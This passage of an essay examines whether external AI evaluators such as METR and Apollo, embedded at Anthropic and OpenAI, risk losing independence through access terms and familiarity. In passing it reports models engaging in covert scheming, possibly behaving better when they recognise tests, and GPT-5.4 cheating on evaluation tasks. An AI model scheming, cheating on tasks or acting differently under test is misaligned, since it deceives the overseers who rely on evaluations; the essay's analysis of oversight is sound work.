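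Some of the coverage comes from OpenAI's opponents, such as the publisher of Mother Jones, which is suing the company. But OpenAI itself acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than the survey METR had proposed. On the published terms, METR's access at Anthropic is clearly better than any evaluator's at OpenAI. Anthropic's other evaluators compare less well, since OpenAI lets all four of its evaluators publish something, while SecureBio still needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

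Anthropic's arrangement has critics too. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared METR's team to resident bank examiners, while admitting that the parallel was imperfect. Krell replies that large banks have whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Those examiners also have legal powers, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. John Strand, another specialist quoted in the article, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

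### When access costs independence

Critics usually want evaluators to have both more access and more independence, but gaining one can mean losing some of the other. The more secrets an evaluator sees, the more control a laboratory will want over what she writes, who watches her and where she works next. Reuters reports that the companies discussed having their own employees observe embedded teams and barring evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once.

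Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also have secrets to protect, such as test questions that a developer must not see in advance. A laboratory that watched the evaluators at work could train its next model on similar questions, perhaps without meaning to cheat, and the evaluators would then overrate the model.

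A ban on working at two laboratories would take away evaluators' standard of comparison. An evaluator who finds 40 unexplained failures in one laboratory's monitoring records can't easily tell whether 40 is a lot unless she has seen another laboratory's records, and after two years she may regard 40 as normal. The Federal Reserve's horizontal examinations, which review several banks together, were meant to prevent this among bank examiners. Under a ban, an individual AI evaluator couldn't make the same kind of comparison.

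The ban does not appear in the announced terms, and METR is working with both companies. But according to Clubic, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects already can't see what METR's team at Anthropic is doing. Anthropic also says it withholds the design of its models partly because evaluators may work for its competitors. So evaluators who want to compare laboratories may have to accept seeing less of each. METR was able to compare four companies for its Frontier Risk Report, but it chose not to draw attention to the comparisons, partly to stay on good terms with the companies.

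### How the five routes might apply

Dependence on access is the best-documented pressure on evaluators, because METR itself says its need for good relationships affected the terms it offered and the redactions it contested. The pressure probably varies between evaluators. METR accepts no fees and has several laboratories to study, so one company could hurt it but not bankrupt it. An evaluator with a single large customer would find it harder to object.

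Some evidence also suggests that an evaluator can have a stake in its partner's success. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a training method that OpenAI and Apollo developed together. In their tests, it reduced covert misbehaviour from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in another. Apollo is now assessing whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would catch them. If Apollo's findings are reassuring, some people will take them as a sign that its earlier work succeeded.

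The idea that this could bias Apollo is an inference, and the joint paper counts somewhat against it. The paper includes warnings that rare but serious failures remained and that the models might have behaved better because they recognised the tests. Evaluators also have a stake in finding faults, since an organisation that never finds any will struggle to persuade donors that laboratories need watching. Anyone who campaigned for embedded evaluation has a reason to want the first attempts to look worthwhile.

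Bias that comes from liking laboratory staff is hard to document. METR's six people at Anthropic now share an office with the staff whose work they judge, and METR has publicly thanked company employees for their help with its Frontier Risk Report. Neither fact shows that friendship made anyone's assessment more lenient. Most contacts at OpenAI have also been short. Six days on site is far less than the years the Mossad spent with the Phalangists, although the examiner in Beim's report thought capture could begin within three weeks.

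Identification could be more of a problem here than in banking. Evaluators often see themselves as protecting the public from dangerous AI, and a similar self-image may have helped officials at the Environmental Protection Agency resist capture. But many of the laboratories' own safety staff see themselves this way too. The two groups may have the same worries, read the same papers and have worked for the same employers. An evaluator can therefore adopt a safety team's view of what is acceptable without feeling that she has sided with the company. This is speculation, and evaluators can also influence laboratory staff. The employees OpenAI dismissed had worked closely with outside evaluators and later argued publicly for giving evaluators more access, though they may already have held those views.

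An evaluator could also generalise too readily from ordinary dealings. A laboratory that has answered her questions promptly for a year might act differently if her next finding threatened to delay a product worth billions of dollars. Testing the models poses a similar difficulty. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to be sure test results mean much outside the specific test settings. But closeness to the laboratory doesn't cause that problem, since a stranger would face it too.

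### What would show a bias

No published study has measured familiarity bias in the evaluation of AI laboratories. The available evidence consists of the terms of agreements, statements by people with a stake in the matter, and a few reports whose tone readers can compare.

METR's reviews of Anthropic come closest to a series. METR (2025) reviewed a pilot risk report and judged that the redactions were justified on balance. METR lists another review in March 2026, and that month also described how one of its staff had spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring. In May it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concludes, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It criticises the rigour of the argument and finds that the staff survey Anthropic cited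 provides little evidence about the overall risk.

This is good evidence that repeated contact didn't stop METR from criticising Anthropic. It is weaker evidence that METR was unbiased, because the reviews covered different documents and an evaluator with no ties to Anthropic might have been even harsher. METR also wrote this review before six of its employees moved into Anthropic's offices.

To measure the bias, a researcher would first have to decide which errors favour the laboratory. METR initially estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks of about 13 hours, but lowered the figure to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that the model had cheated on some tasks. A salesman would prefer the higher number, but a safety officer who wants permission to release the model might prefer the lower one. An evaluator fond of the company could therefore lean either way, depending on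 whether she spent her time with the salesman or the safety officer.

The researcher would also need a second opinion on the same evidence. A laboratory could give identical training records to its embedded evaluators and to a team that had never worked with it, and have both write down their conclusions before comparing notes. The new team would need enough time to learn the systems, or the comparison would mostly measure its unfamiliarity with them. METR and Apollo are both about to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's models, but their assignments differ, so even a clear disagreement between them would be hard to interpret.
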